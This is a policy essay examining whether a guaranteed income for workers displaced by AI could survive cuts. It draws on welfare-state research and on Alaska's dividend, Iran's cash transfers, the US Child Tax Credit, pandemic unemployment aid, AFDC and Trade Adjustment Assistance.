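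In the first case, the people doing the remaining tasks could still bring the economy to a halt, which would give them a strong position, but they might not use it on behalf of those living on the guarantee. In the second case, hardly anyone could threaten to stop work. The new income would also go to very few people, since capital is far more concentrated than earnings. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the Gini coefficient for ownership of public shares in the United States is over 0.9, on a scale from 0 (complete equality) to 1 (one person has everything).

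Rich democracies already support millions of people whose work they do not need. Governments pay pensioners and severely disabled people even though neither group has much power to strike, which shows that votes and moral beliefs help sustain support. This is weaker evidence about a fully automated economy, because today's workers pay for pensions knowing that they will need them too, while the owners of AI companies would have no similar reason to think they might one day live on a basic income.

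Norway is a more encouraging example than the countries that inspired the idea of a resource curse. It was a well-established democracy before it found oil, and it has put much of the revenue into a public fund. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from work. But most Norwegians still have jobs and pay taxes, so their government still depends on them.

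A guarantee might also become so cheap that few people would bother to oppose it. If it costs 20% of national output today and output quadruples, providing the same purchasing power would cost only 5%. Even selfish owners might be willing to pay that to avoid social unrest. Recipients would avoid poverty but fall further and further behind, with little means of demanding more.

Owning capital could give people a firmer claim to income than an annual budget does. Growiec and colleagues discuss "universal basic capital", in which everyone receives an equal stake in companies or in a public investment fund, and the payments grow with the capital. They argue that people must not be able to sell their stakes, or ownership would become concentrated again. They also suspect that capital owners would have more incentive to evade taxes or move their wealth abroad under a tax-funded UBI. However, a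 stake in a company is only as secure as the government and courts that enforce it, and Kulveit and co-authors expect these institutions to become less responsive to ordinary people.

For now, workers still have some bargaining power because employers need them. Weinberg described American demand for labour as pressing against a shrinking workforce. If the argument about lost bargaining power is right, early in an AI transition there would be too few recipients to protect a guarantee by voting, and by the end they might have too little influence to protect it. Their position would be strongest in between, when many people relied on the guarantee but employers and tax authorities still needed a large part of the population. Nobody knows how long that period would last, but it might be shorter than the time between two elections if AI took over the remaining work quickly.

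## Are universal benefits harder to cut than targeted ones?

Universal benefits are not clearly harder to cut than targeted ones when a government wants to save money, though countries that rely less on means tests tend to spend more. Many supporters of universal benefits think a government should pay everyone, including people who do not need the money, because cutting a benefit that most voters receive is politically dangerous. The question matters for an income guarantee because its design might protect it if displaced workers cannot rely on their numbers or bargaining power.

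### The paradox of redistribution

In *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality*, Korpi and Palme (1998) made the classic argument that the more a country targets benefits at the poor, the less it reduces poverty and inequality. Targeting gives the poor a larger share of the budget, but most voters gain nothing from a targeted benefit, so they have less reason to support a large budget.

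In a hypothetical group of ten adults, two have no income, six earn $50,000 and two earn $150,000. A targeted scheme pays $12,000 a year to the two with no income, while a universal scheme pays the same to all ten. A flat tax on earnings funds either scheme.

| | Targeted | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rate | 4% | 20% |
| Total spending | $24,000 | $120,000 |
| Net effect on someone with no income | +$12,000 | +$12,000 |
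| Net effect on someone earning $50,000 | −$2,000 | +$2,000 |
| Net effect on someone earning $150,000 | −$6,000 | −$18,000 |

Suppose the six middle earners, who are a majority, can change the tax rate. Under the targeted scheme, halving it to 2% would save each of them $1,000 and leave the poor with $6,000 each. Completely selfish middle earners would abolish the scheme. Under the universal scheme, middle earners would want a higher rate. A 30% tax would pay everyone $18,000 and raise a middle earner's net gain to $3,000. The poor would then get three times as much as under the reduced targeted scheme, although only a fifth of the universal spending goes to them. The example assumes that nobody works less when taxes rise.

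Formal models give similar results. In one by De Donder and Hindriks (1998), described in Coady's *In Search of a Paradox of Redistribution* (2023), selfish voters support a means-tested benefit only if well over half of them can receive it. Moene and Wallerstein (2001) allowed voters to value the benefit as insurance against losing their own income, but in their simulations support still disappeared when fewer than two thirds of people received it. Governments have paid benefits to much smaller groups for generations, so voters must have other motives too.

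The paradox supports a UBI less than it may appear to, because Palme and Korpi also warned against equal payments to all. If a flat payment is low, better-off people buy private pensions and insurance, which do little for the poor. They preferred systems that covered everyone but paid more to people who had earned more. A modest UBI might replace too little of a middle earner's pay to give her much of a stake in public provision.

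### Which parts of the argument hold up

Korpi and Palme compared 11 rich countries, using data from around 1985. They did not test whether universal benefits change which classes side with each other, or whether those alliances affect the budget. *Two decades after Korpi and Palme's "paradox of redistribution"* (Gugushvili and Laenen, 2021) divides the argument into separate steps and reviews the research on each. The table is based mainly on that review.

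| Claim | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Support for redistribution is higher where benefits are less targeted | Mostly yes |
| This is because the middle class sides with the working class | No |
| Higher support leads to larger budgets | Unclear; large budgets may create support instead |
| More universal welfare states have larger budgets | Mostly yes |
| Larger budgets reduce poverty and inequality | Yes |
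| Good public benefits reduce the demand for private ones, which are less equal | Little evidence, and it conflicts |
| Targeting leads to less redistribution overall | True of the 1985 data, disputed since |

The claim that universal benefits unite the middle and working classes has the least evidence behind it. If it were true, the two classes' opinions should differ less in Scandinavia than in English-speaking countries, but nearly all studies find similar class differences in both. Gugushvili and Laenen mention other reasons why universal systems might be popular. More people of every class receive something, people may think the system is fairer and harder to abuse, and there is less public argument about who deserves help. A strong belief in solidarity may also lead a country to adopt both universal benefits and more equal wages, in which case the benefits would not be the cause of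 its low inequality.

Studies disagree about the overall result partly because they measure universality differently. Palme and Korpi measured how much of the money went to people on low incomes. By that measure, a payment to all single parents looks targeted if most single parents are poor. Jacques and Noël (2018) combined the share of benefits that depend on an income test with the private share of all social spending. In 20 OECD countries between 2000 and 2011, they found that more universal systems had higher spending, and higher spending was associated with less poverty. The link between universality and spending may partly result from their measure, because high public spending tends to make the private share smaller.

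*Paradoxes of Social Policy* (Brady and Bostic, 2015) treats universality and targeting as separate features, since a country can pay benefits to everyone and still give the poor more. Countries with more universal systems had less poverty, but their residents were no more supportive of redistribution. Support was lower in countries where a larger share of the money went to the poor, but those countries did not have smaller welfare budgets or more poverty. So heavier targeting may make redistribution less popular without leaving the poor worse off.

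The overall link between universal benefits and greater redistribution has also weakened. Kenworthy (2011) confirmed it for 1985 but found it had disappeared by 2005. Marx, Salanauskaite and Verbist, in *The paradox of redistribution revisited*, found hardly any link in a larger group of countries. *Benefits targeting 'weakly linked' to redistribution*, a summary of their work, reports that targeting was, if anything, associated with slightly more redistribution, especially in countries that spent a lot. One likely reason is that governments had extended means-tested benefits to low-paid workers, who get more sympathy than people without jobs.

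Coady's results suggest that the paradox depends on the type of benefit. In data from 28 high-income countries, he found strong evidence for it in social insurance, which is mostly pensions, but little in social assistance. He doubts that comparisons between countries are a good test for social assistance, because governments change it often. Pensions change slowly and often have strong legal protection. An income guarantee for people without work would look more like social assistance, unless the government tied it to past contributions.

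### Do universal benefits survive cuts?

A country can spend more on universal benefits than on targeted ones and still cut them. Pierson's 1994 study of the Reagan and Thatcher governments, as described by Gugushvili and Laenen, found that universal programmes such as unemployment benefits and payments for children lost more than means-tested ones. Pierson argued that politicians who want large savings look for large budgets to cut. Polls also showed that voters disliked cuts to the already meagre help for the poor, even if they agreed with harsh talk about claimants.

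Neither design has a clear advantage in wider comparisons. Nelson (2007) followed benefits in 18 OECD countries from 1990 to 2002. Pensions, sickness insurance and unemployment insurance held up slightly better than means-tested assistance. But in nearly half of the countries, means-tested assistance held up better than at least one of those three. Kenworthy found no link between how targeted a country's benefits were and how its redistribution changed between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s.

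These results are hard to reconcile with the simple claim that a benefit for everyone is safe from cuts. They are weaker evidence about a UBI, because most of the "universal" programmes in these studies were social insurance, which pays only people who are old, ill or out of work.

### What "universal" bundles together

People who praise universal benefits often have state pensions in mind. The British state pension goes to nearly all older people, depends on past contributions, rises automatically each year and supports people most voters like, so it is unclear from its success which of these features protects it.

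Broad coverage does not seem to be enough to protect a benefit from cuts, though it may help make the benefit's budget large in the first place. British child benefit reached almost every family with children in the 1980s and went to a sympathetic group, but it still lost value under Thatcher.

Past contributions probably make a benefit slightly harder to cut. Claimants can say they earned the money, and social insurance had a small advantage in Nelson's comparison. But unemployment insurance also rests on contributions, and it was still cut in the 1980s. Contributions would also do little to protect young people whom AI prevents from starting a career.

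**Automatic indexation** keeps a benefit from losing value unnoticed as prices and wages rise. Both the insurance schemes and the means-tested assistance in Nelson's study fell well behind wages. Britain's "triple lock" raises the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth or 2.5%, so a government has to break the promise openly to save money.

Indexation could also reduce public support for a benefit, because spending keeps rising. The share of Britons wanting more spending on retired people exceeded the share wanting less by 70 percentage points in 2008, but by only 34 in 2025. De Vries and Baumberg Geiger suggest that people may be reacting to the triple lock. The triple lock cannot explain most of the fall, though, because the gap had already shrunk to 41 points by 2013, when the policy was still new. The 2025 survey also included a reminder that more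 spending would probably mean higher taxes. Even so, the share wanting less spending on pensions has never exceeded 7% in these surveys.

The public seems to care most about whether the recipients are sympathetic. In 2025, among Britons who opposed more spending on welfare for the poor, 67% wanted to spend less on the unemployed, but only 11% wanted to spend less on disabled people who cannot work. The table shows all the groups in the survey, with figures for the whole public in the middle column.

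| Group | Net support for more spending | Opponents of more welfare spending who wanted less for this group |
|---|---|---|
| Carers | +51 | 10% |
| Disabled people who cannot work | +43 | 11% |
| Parents on very low incomes | +39 | 18% |
| Retired people | +34 | 13% |
| Single parents | +16 | 28% |
| Unemployed people | −28 | 67% |

Benefit design cannot explain these differences. Unemployed people, parents on very low incomes and disabled people who cannot work all rely heavily on means-tested Universal Credit. Yet net support for spending on low-paid parents was 67 points higher than for spending on unemployed people, and slightly higher than for spending on retired people, who have a contributory pension.

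Party loyalty explains only some of the differences in support for welfare spending. According to NatCen's *Public backs disability benefits across political divide* (2026), 40% of right-leaning voters wanted more spending on disabled people who cannot work, and 10% wanted less. Green supporters favoured welfare spending the most overall, but 31% of them wanted more spending on the unemployed and 28% wanted less.

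### The British reversals of 2025

Cutting a benefit can be hard when the public sympathises with the people who receive it. Britain's Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps disabled people with extra living costs, whatever their income and whether or not they work. Claimants score points according to how much help they need with everyday activities, and need at least eight to qualify. In 2025, the Labour government proposed also requiring at least four points on a single activity, so that several milder difficulties would no longer be enough. Most of the public opposed the cuts, many Labour MPs rebelled, and the government withdrew the change.

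Voters did not object to strict rules in principle. When de Vries and Baumberg Geiger asked how much help with cooking a disabled person should need to qualify for extra money, 73% chose a level worth at least four points or said nobody should get money for needing such help. The comparison with PIP is rough, because the survey asked about one task at a time. But the result fits their view that opinion depended on which claimants people had in mind. The government had talked about young people with mild anxiety or depression, while newspapers reported that older people with bad backs and arthritis would lose the most.

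Most voters do not receive Personal Independence Payment (PIP), so narrow self-interest cannot explain the opposition to cutting it, though many people have a disabled relative or fear becoming disabled. PIP is universal only in that it has no income test.

PIP's lack of an income test may still have helped protect it. The government dropped its change to PIP but went ahead with halving the health-related part of Universal Credit, which is means-tested, for most new claimants. This is the best evidence from 2025 that means-tested benefits are easier to cut, but the two cases differ in other ways. PIP also goes to disabled people with jobs, while the Universal Credit payment goes to people whose health limits their ability to work, and voters may find it harder to tell them apart from the unemployed. The Universal Credit cut also spared most existing claimants, who would have had the most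 reason to protest.

The government also retreated on the winter fuel payment, a lump sum that had gone to pensioners regardless of income. In 2024, it restricted the payment to pensioners on means-tested benefits. After lasting public anger, it restored the payment in 2025 for those with incomes of up to £35,000. This case fits the theory of universality better, since millions of pensioners lost money at once. But the restored payment still excluded better-off pensioners, which suggests that voters were not mainly defending the principle that every pensioner should receive it.

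Sympathy can also weaken if people start to picture a different kind of claimant. In Ipsos' *Welfare polling* (2026), a July survey of 998 British adults, 46% thought a main cause of the rise in disability and health claims was that more people were cheating or exaggerating their conditions. The share who blamed benefits being too easy to get was 43%, up eight points since March 2025. De Vries and Baumberg Geiger note that many countries have justified cuts to disability benefits by claiming that only less deserving disabled people would lose out. People tend to rank wheelchair users and people with schizophrenia near the top for deservingness, and those with depression or asthma near the bottom.

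Displaced workers who could not find another job would start in a weaker political position, because a benefit for them would be a benefit for the unemployed. A UBI might help because it would go to everyone, including carers, pensioners and laid-off programmers, so a politician could not cut it for the programmers alone without first introducing an eligibility test. This seems a better argument for universality than the middle class's financial stake, but nobody has tested it on a UBI large enough to live on. Critics could still object that some healthy recipients do not work.

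### The objection of cost

In the example of ten adults, the universal scheme spends five times as much as the targeted one to give the poor the same amount. Jacobin's *Universal Benefits Are Actually Cheaper Than Means-Tested Ones* (2022) argues that such comparisons are an accounting trick because they ignore taxes. A government could pay everyone $12,000 and raise each earner's taxes by $12,000. Total spending would be $120,000 instead of $24,000, but everyone would have the same amount left as under the targeted scheme.

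This reply is correct, but it weakens the political argument for paying everyone. If the government taxes back the whole payment, a middle earner is again $2,000 worse off and has no financial reason to defend the scheme. In the original universal scheme, making her better off means taking $18,000 from each high earner instead of $6,000. A universal benefit therefore cannot easily give the middle class a real stake without costing more than a targeted one, unless people notice the monthly payment more than the taxes that fund it.

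They might just as easily notice the taxes. A thermostatic response would probably depend on the size of the whole programme rather than each voter's net gain. In the example, moving from the targeted to the universal scheme raises the tax rate from 4% to 20%. Scandinavians, who already have high-spending welfare states, are often less keen on further redistribution than Southern Europeans, but this does not mean they want cuts. Gugushvili and Laenen report that researchers have looked for a level of spending beyond which support for redistribution starts to fall, but have not found one.

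Careful targeting can also save a lot of money. Around 2005, Australia's benefits reduced inequality by as much as France's with about half the spending (Whiteford 2008). A majority can have a stake in a scheme without everyone receiving it. If the scheme in the example paid only the eight people on low and middle incomes, a 16% tax would be enough to fund it, and each middle earner would gain $4,000 instead of $2,000. But each high earner would lose $24,000, which would give the people with the most political influence even more reason to oppose the scheme.

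Most Danish benefits have no means test, but the poor still receive more than the rich. Countries achieve this by limiting how far pensions rise with past earnings and by paying generous benefits to people of working age. *Targeting within universalism* (Jacques and Noël, 2020) found that this compromise redistributes better than targeting alone and costs less than a purely universal system. Similarly, a study of child benefits in 26 EU countries found that child poverty fell most where governments paid all families but gave poorer ones more.

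A guarantee may not need to start universal either. Garcia-Fuente (2021), in *The Paradox of Redistribution in Time*, used 479 surveys from 53 countries to track how benefits changed between 1967 and 2018. Countries that had focused on the poor, including Ireland, Britain, Canada and Norway, increased redistribution by extending benefits to people with higher incomes. Each extension brought in people who were already paying for the system, which reduced conflict between taxpayers and recipients. In Latin America, where benefits had first gone to better-off workers, extending them to the poor proved much harder. A guarantee could therefore begin with displaced workers on low incomes and later include people in low-paid jobs and middle earners. But these extensions took decades, and displaced workers might need political allies much sooner.

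## What happened to real cash programmes when politics or budgets turned?

A government can keep a benefit in law while its value falls, so recipients lose money without a vote to cut it. Of six well-known cash programmes, five American and one Iranian, only one ended through an open vote to replace it. Three ended on or before dates that Congress had written into law. The other two still exist but pay much less than they once did.

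### Alaska's shrinking dividend

Since 1982, Alaska has paid a yearly dividend to almost every resident, including children, whatever their income. The dividend is too small to live on, but it is the closest thing to a UBI that any rich democracy has kept going for decades. The money comes from the Permanent Fund, in which the state invests part of its oil revenue.

For most of that time, the state set the payment by formula. It added up the fund's income over the previous five years, took 21% of the total and paid out half of that in equal dividends to everyone who qualified. Because the formula used five years of income, one bad year on the stock market could not wipe out the payment.

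Alaskans were attached to this arrangement. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. But the state has no income tax or statewide sales tax, so it had few other ways to close its deficit when oil prices collapsed after 2014. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the money for dividends, and each person received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. A serving state senator and two former senators sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the formula did not oblige the state to pay, because the legislature had to approve the spending every year.

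Fortune (2025) reports that lawmakers widely regard the dividend formula as unaffordable and now set the amount themselves during budget negotiations. Since 2018 they have also used the fund's earnings to pay for public services, so the dividend competes with schools and police for the same money. In 2024 the dividend received 25% of the draw on the fund, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska lawmakers settle on roughly $1,650 PFD, energy relief amount* (2024). About 600,000 people receive the dividend, so each $100 cut from it frees about $60 million for other spending.

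| Year | Dividend | Extra energy payment | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | None | Last payment under the formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | None | Governor vetoed half the money |
| 2020 | $992 | None | Pandemic |
| 2021 | $1,114 | None | Governor had proposed $2,350 |
| 2022 | $2,622 | $662 | Very high oil prices |
| 2024 | $1,404 | $298 | Dividend got a quarter of the draw |
| 2025 | $1,000 | None | Falling oil revenue |
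| 2026 | $1,000 | $200 | War with Iran raised oil prices |

After inflation, the 2025 dividend of $1,000 was the lowest since payments began, the Juneau Empire reported. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, or about $3,300 at 2025 prices. The state expected much less oil revenue in 2025 and cut services as well. Republicans in the minority voted against the small dividend, but Alaska Public Media (2025) noted that, unlike in previous years, the amount was not contentious among budget negotiators. That may be a worse sign for supporters of a guarantee than the 2016 veto, because it shows that a payment of half the old size had become normal nine years later.

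In April 2026 the Alaska House passed a budget with a $1,500 dividend (KTOO, *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend*, 2026). The final budget kept the dividend at $1,000 and added $200, which KSTK (2026) describes as a way to share the state's gains from high oil prices.

Cutting an equal payment such as Alaska's dividend takes the same amount from everyone, so the poor lose the largest share of their income. If each person loses $1,000, a family of four loses 8% of its income if it earns $50,000, but only 1% if it earns $400,000. The richer family would probably lose more from a new income tax than from the cut, which gives it a financial reason to prefer a smaller dividend. In *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, Keithley (2026) defends the dividend as a source of investment income for people who otherwise have little. Across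 the United States, the top fifth of households averaged about $10,200 in interest, dividends, rent and similar income in 2024, while the middle fifth averaged about $1,300.

A public fund that owned shares in AI companies could face the same conflict. If AI also reduced wage tax revenue, the government would want the fund's earnings for public services just when displaced workers most needed the dividend.

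### Inflation in Iran

Iran's payments were much larger relative to people's incomes. In December 2010 the government stopped holding down the prices of energy and bread, and some energy prices rose to nine times their old level. In return, it began paying almost all households a monthly sum per person equal to 28% of median income per head. Enami, Lustig and Taqdiri (2019), in *Fiscal policy, inequality, and poverty in Iran*, explain that the government paid everyone to win political support, since better-off families were losing cheap fuel too. They estimate that without the payments about 22% of Iranians would have been poor in 2011 and 2012, instead of 12%.

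People used less energy once it was expensive, and in the first 18 months the payments cost almost twice as much as the higher prices brought in. The government printed money to fill the gap, according to the Economic Research Forum (2015), a network of economists who study the Middle East. The resulting inflation turned people against the programme, and parliament blocked further increases in energy prices. International sanctions then cut oil exports by half, the currency collapsed, and prices rose even faster.

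The government barely raised the payment as prices rose. The Economic Research Forum (2018) calculated that prices increased by 136.5% in five years, and that inflation had halved the payment's original value by the end of that period. It proposed ending payments to the richest 40% of people and giving the money to the poorest 40%.

Iran's government had already tried a milder measure in 2014, when it decided to stop paying the richest fifth. Public pressure stopped it from carrying out the plan, and Enami and colleagues report that five years later it had removed very few rich people. The government apparently found it safer to let some 75 million people lose money gradually than to take the whole payment from 15 million at once.

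By April 2025, the monthly payment was worth only $3.74 to $5 per person in the groups that still qualified, according to Iran International's *Around 30 percent of Iranians live under the poverty line now*. In 2010 it had been worth more than $40. The dollar comparison exaggerates the loss, because the Iranian currency fell faster than domestic prices rose, but the payment had still lost most of its purchasing power. President Masoud Pezeshkian's government then set out to end payments to the richest 30% of the population, about 27 million people. A member of parliament warned that this could cause protests even though the sums were small.

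In January 2026, during protests over the cost of living, Iran's government tried a similar bargain. It ended a cheap exchange rate for importers, which made food more expensive, and offered people a credit of about $7 a month for certain goods. A person's minimum needs cost roughly $200 a month. The cabinet first planned to include 70% of citizens, then 80%, and finally included everyone, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran rolls out $7 payments to quell affordability protests*.

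This wide coverage may not have lasted a year. *Iran Regime's Unfulfilled Food Voucher Promises Leave Millions Facing Exclusion* (Miller, 2026) reported in October that the government had tightened the rules, that 15 million people might lose the credit and that a promised increase was late. The outlet is openly hostile to the Iranian government, so the figure may be too high.

Iran is a poor guide to what a rich democracy would do, because its government does not depend on free elections and few countries have faced such severe sanctions. But any government could repeat the original budget's mistake by promising a guarantee before it knows how much an AI tax will raise. It might then also have to choose between borrowing, printing money and breaking its promise.

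### Two American benefits with an expiry date

In March 2021, Congress expanded the Child Tax Credit for one year, and the government borrowed to cover the cost. The ordinary credit was worth up to $2,000 per child, but parents with very low earnings received less, and those with none received nothing. The expansion raised the maximum to $3,600 for children under six and $3,000 for older children, and included parents with no earnings. From July to December, the government paid half the credit in monthly instalments of up to $300 per child, which reached the families of about 60 million children.

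By the Census Bureau's broader measure, child poverty fell to 5.2% in 2021, the lowest on record, and rose to 12.4% in 2022. The expiry of the larger child tax credit explains only part of the increase, because one-off pandemic payments had also ended.

The expansion would expire unless Congress extended it, so its opponents did not have to pass a bill to end it. Most Democrats wanted to keep it, and the House voted in November 2021 to extend it for another year. The Senate was evenly divided, so the bill needed every Democratic senator's vote. Joe Manchin of West Virginia announced on 19 December that he would not support it. He objected to the cost and wanted parents to have to work to qualify.

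Recipients had little time to organise. The last monthly payment arrived four days before Manchin's announcement, and most families noticed the loss only in January. In the spring they received the other half of the credit as a tax refund, which may have made the loss less obvious. The next national election was not until November.

Recipients also did not clearly reward the party that had paid them. Polls by Morning Consult suggested that they turned away from the Democrats after the payments stopped, although the Democrats had tried to continue them. President Biden was losing popularity for other reasons, so we cannot tell from the polls how much the credit mattered. Similarly, a randomised experiment by Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found that giving low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years hardly changed their political views or how much they took part in politics.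 However, those payments came from a private organisation, so recipients had no government programme to defend.

The smaller credit survived, but it stayed at $2,000 from 2018 to 2024 while inflation removed about a fifth of its value. In 2025 Congress raised it to $2,200 and linked it to prices, but still gave little or nothing to the parents with the lowest earnings, who had gained most from the 2021 expansion.

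Congress also put end dates on the extra unemployment benefits it introduced in the pandemic. From April to July 2020, the federal government added $600 a week to every claim. Ganong, Noel and Vavra (2020) estimated that this entitled about three quarters of eligible workers to more than they had earned in their jobs. Unemployment was still around 10% when the payments stopped. In late December Congress introduced a new supplement of $300 a week, which it later extended to September 2021. Other temporary programmes covered self-employed people and those who had used up their ordinary benefits.

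By spring 2021, employers were complaining that they could not fill vacancies, and many governors blamed the benefits. Montana's governor announced on 4 May that the state would leave the federal programmes early. Another 25 states followed, and all but one of the 26 had Republican governors. The first states stopped paying on 12 June, less than six weeks after Montana's announcement. Claimants sued in several states, and a court in Maryland kept the payments going there, but most claimants had too little time to do much.

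About half the states ended the benefits early, so economists could compare people who lost them with similar people elsewhere who kept them. *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance* (Coombs, Dube and colleagues, 2021) did this with the bank records of about 19,000 low-income workers. By early August, the early endings had cut the share on unemployment benefits by 35 percentage points and raised the share in work by 4.4 points, or roughly one extra person in work for every eight who lost benefits. Each week, people on average received $278 less in benefits, earned $14 more and spent $145 less.

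Holzer, Hubbard and Strain (2021) found a larger effect in the government's monthly household survey. They estimated that ending benefits early increased the rate at which unemployed people aged 25 to 54 found work by about two thirds, and that national unemployment would have been about 0.3 percentage points lower that summer if every state had done the same. Their estimate is less precise because the survey includes few unemployed people in each state. The bank records, however, cover a poorer group than the unemployed as a whole. Both studies found that ending benefits moved some people into work, but neither suggests that most of those affected quickly found a job.

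British respondents had treated pandemic claimants as blameless exceptions, and American governors acted as if the exception ended once vacancies returned. In a jobless boom, governors would have fewer vacancies to point to, but they could still cite a local shortage of nurses or builders to argue against paying former office workers.

### How America replaced its main welfare programme

For six decades, Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) was the main American cash benefit for poor families, most of them single mothers and their children. The federal government and the states shared the cost, and anyone who met the conditions had a legal right to the money. But states set the amounts and seldom raised them in line with prices. In the typical state, the maximum payment lost nearly half its purchasing power between 1970 and 1996, the year Congress replaced AFDC.

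In *Why Americans Hate Welfare* (1999), the political scientist Martin Gilens argued that race was a major reason for the programme's unpopularity. Most Americans wanted to spend more on the poor but less on "welfare", because they thought welfare recipients did not want to work. White Americans who believed that Black people were lazy were especially likely to oppose welfare. The news encouraged them to associate welfare with Black people. In three leading news magazines between 1988 and 1992, 62% of the poor people pictured were Black, compared with 29% of poor Americans.

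Ideas about work had also changed. When Congress created the programme in 1935, most people expected mothers to stay at home. By the 1990s most mothers had jobs, and many of them saw no reason to pay others to stay at home when they could not afford to do so themselves. The effect of this change is hard to separate from that of race, because the racial stereotype was about work. But Soss, Schram and colleagues (2001) found that states where Black people made up more of the caseload tended to adopt stricter rules after the reform. If work norms alone had mattered, the racial mix should have made little difference.

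President Bill Clinton, who had promised to "end welfare as we know it", vetoed two Republican bills before signing a third in August 1996. Anti-poverty groups protested, and three senior officials resigned. Recipients had few allies in Congress, where House Democrats split evenly over the bill.

The replacement, Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), removed the legal right to benefits, required recipients to work and set a five-year limit on federal support for most families. It also gave each state a fixed block grant. Under AFDC, a state that cut benefits by a dollar saved at most 50 cents, because it lost the federal share. A state can now pay fewer families and use the money for other purposes, such as child care or college scholarships.

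The grants have totalled about $16.5 billion a year ever since, and inflation has removed about half their value. Only about a quarter of TANF money now goes to families as cash. In 1996, 68 of every 100 poor families with children received AFDC, and by the early 2020s about 21 in 100 received TANF. Many mothers found work in the boom of the late 1990s, with help from a larger Earned Income Tax Credit, but these figures cover only families who were still poor.

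A fixed grant is particularly unsuited to a sudden rise in unemployment. Between 2008 and 2010, the number of Americans on food stamps, for which federal funding grows automatically, increased by roughly 40%, while the number of families on TANF grew by only about 15%. If Congress funded an income guarantee with a block grant and AI displaced far more people than expected, the states would have to find the extra money themselves or turn people away.

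### Compensation for losing a job to trade

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is the closest American precedent for a benefit reserved for people displaced by AI. Congress created it in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to imports, partly to win support for lower tariffs. It paid for retraining and gave people extra months of income while they trained. Workers, their union or their employer had to petition the Labor Department, which investigated whether trade had contributed to the layoffs at that workplace.

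This kept TAA small. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared American areas that faced more and less competition from Chinese imports. Areas with more competition received more government money of many kinds, but disability payments rose over 30 times as much per person as TAA payments. Many people harmed by trade evidently relied on programmes that did not require them to show why they were out of work.

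TAA seems to have helped many of the workers who used it, but slowly. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, compared workers whose petitions went to stricter and more lenient Labor Department investigators. He estimated that approval raised a worker's earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. A Mathematica evaluation for the Labor Department (2012) found that participants were earning less than similar workers four years after their layoffs. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hyman's estimate, because people in training give up months of pay.

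TAA may also have softened the political reaction to trade. In *Costly Jobs* (2011), Margalit found that in the 2004 presidential election, counties that had lost jobs to foreign competition turned against George W. Bush more than those that had lost jobs for other reasons. The effect was substantially smaller where the Labor Department had approved more of the affected workers for TAA. This is more encouraging than the European research on automation, in which generous benefits did little to prevent a backlash. TAA went specifically to people harmed by trade, so they could see it as an answer to their complaint. But counties with more approvals may have differed in other ways, such as having unions that were better at helping workers with petitions.

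Despite this, the Labor Department stopped approving new groups of workers in July 2022, when TAA's legal authority ran out. Democrats wanted to renew it. Republicans had often agreed to do so in exchange for giving the president more power to negotiate trade deals, but by 2022 neither party was keen on new trade deals. TAA's main defenders, unions and politicians from manufacturing areas, no longer had anything to offer in return.

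Eligibility for a similar AI benefit would be even harder to prove. Imports are at least recorded at the border, and young people who were never hired would have no layoff to investigate.

### Surviving in law, shrinking in value

The six programmes differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove what makes a benefit last. They are also familiar examples because they ran into trouble, so they are no guide to how often benefits run into trouble. American state pensions, which Congress linked to prices in the 1970s, would look very different in the same table.

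| Programme | Main recipients | Source of money | First major loss | Fate in law | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's dividend | Nearly all residents | Oil fund | After 34 years | Still exists | At its lowest in 2025 |
| Iran's transfers | At first, nearly everyone | Energy prices and new money | Within five years | Still exist, for fewer people | A small fraction of the 2010 level |
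| Expanded Child Tax Credit | Most families with children | Borrowing | After six monthly payments | Expired; smaller credit remains | Smaller credit lost a fifth by 2024 |
| Pandemic unemployment supplements | Unemployed people | Borrowing | After four months | Expired | Nothing left |
| AFDC | Poor single mothers | Federal and state taxes | During the 1970s | Replaced in 1996 | Block grant has lost about half |
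| TAA | Workers displaced by trade | Federal budget | After 60 years | Closed to new groups in 2022 | Nothing for the newly displaced |

Only the two programmes that paid nearly everyone still exist in roughly their original form. This gives some support to the idea behind the paradox of redistribution, that a benefit is safer when most voters receive it. But broad coverage did much more to keep the programmes running than to protect the amount they paid. In both places, politicians found it easier to pay everyone less than to exclude a large group.

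Inflation halved the value of Iran's payments in about five years and that of the American block grant in almost thirty. A displaced worker of 50 could live with the American rate until retirement, though she would feel the loss, but the Iranian rate would ruin her within a few years. Linking the payments to prices would have prevented most of both losses, if the governments could afford it. A rule in ordinary law may not be enough, however, since Alaska's legislature was able to stop following its formula.

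An expiry date does more harm to a cash programme than inflation does when a majority is narrow. Supporters of the expanded Child Tax Credit needed every Democratic senator to keep the expansion, so a single refusal was enough to end it. Without an expiry date, opponents would have needed a majority to repeal it. Congress chose a single year partly to reduce the official cost of the bill, and it would be much more tempted to do so for something as expensive as an income guarantee.

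A separate source of money did little to protect payments either. Alaska's constitution prevents politicians from spending the Permanent Fund's principal, and the fund has survived intact, but the constitution does not guarantee residents any of the earnings. A public AI fund would work as an income guarantee only if the payments were protected as well as the fund.

### Bans on local pilots

Some opponents of cash payments have sought to ban even temporary pilots. American cities, counties and charities have run more than 160 guaranteed-income pilots, which typically give a few hundred dollars a month to a limited number of people on low incomes. The Foundation for Government Accountability's *Guaranteed Failure*, which urges more states to ban the pilots, lists five that have done so: Arkansas (the first, in 2023), Idaho, Iowa, South Dakota and Kansas. Democratic governors vetoed bans in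 Wisconsin and Arizona. According to Michigan Public's *After a boom in cash aid to tackle poverty, some states are* (2024), some of the states that passed bans had no pilots to stop.

Cost can hardly be the main reason for banning the pilots. Iowa's only one paid $500 a month to 110 people, or $660,000 a year, and its backers included businesses and charities. The Gazette reported that the ban's sponsor nevertheless called such programmes "socialism on steroids". The Foundation for Government Accountability is more worried that activists are using the pilots to build a case for a national UBI. It also argues that the pilots discourage work.

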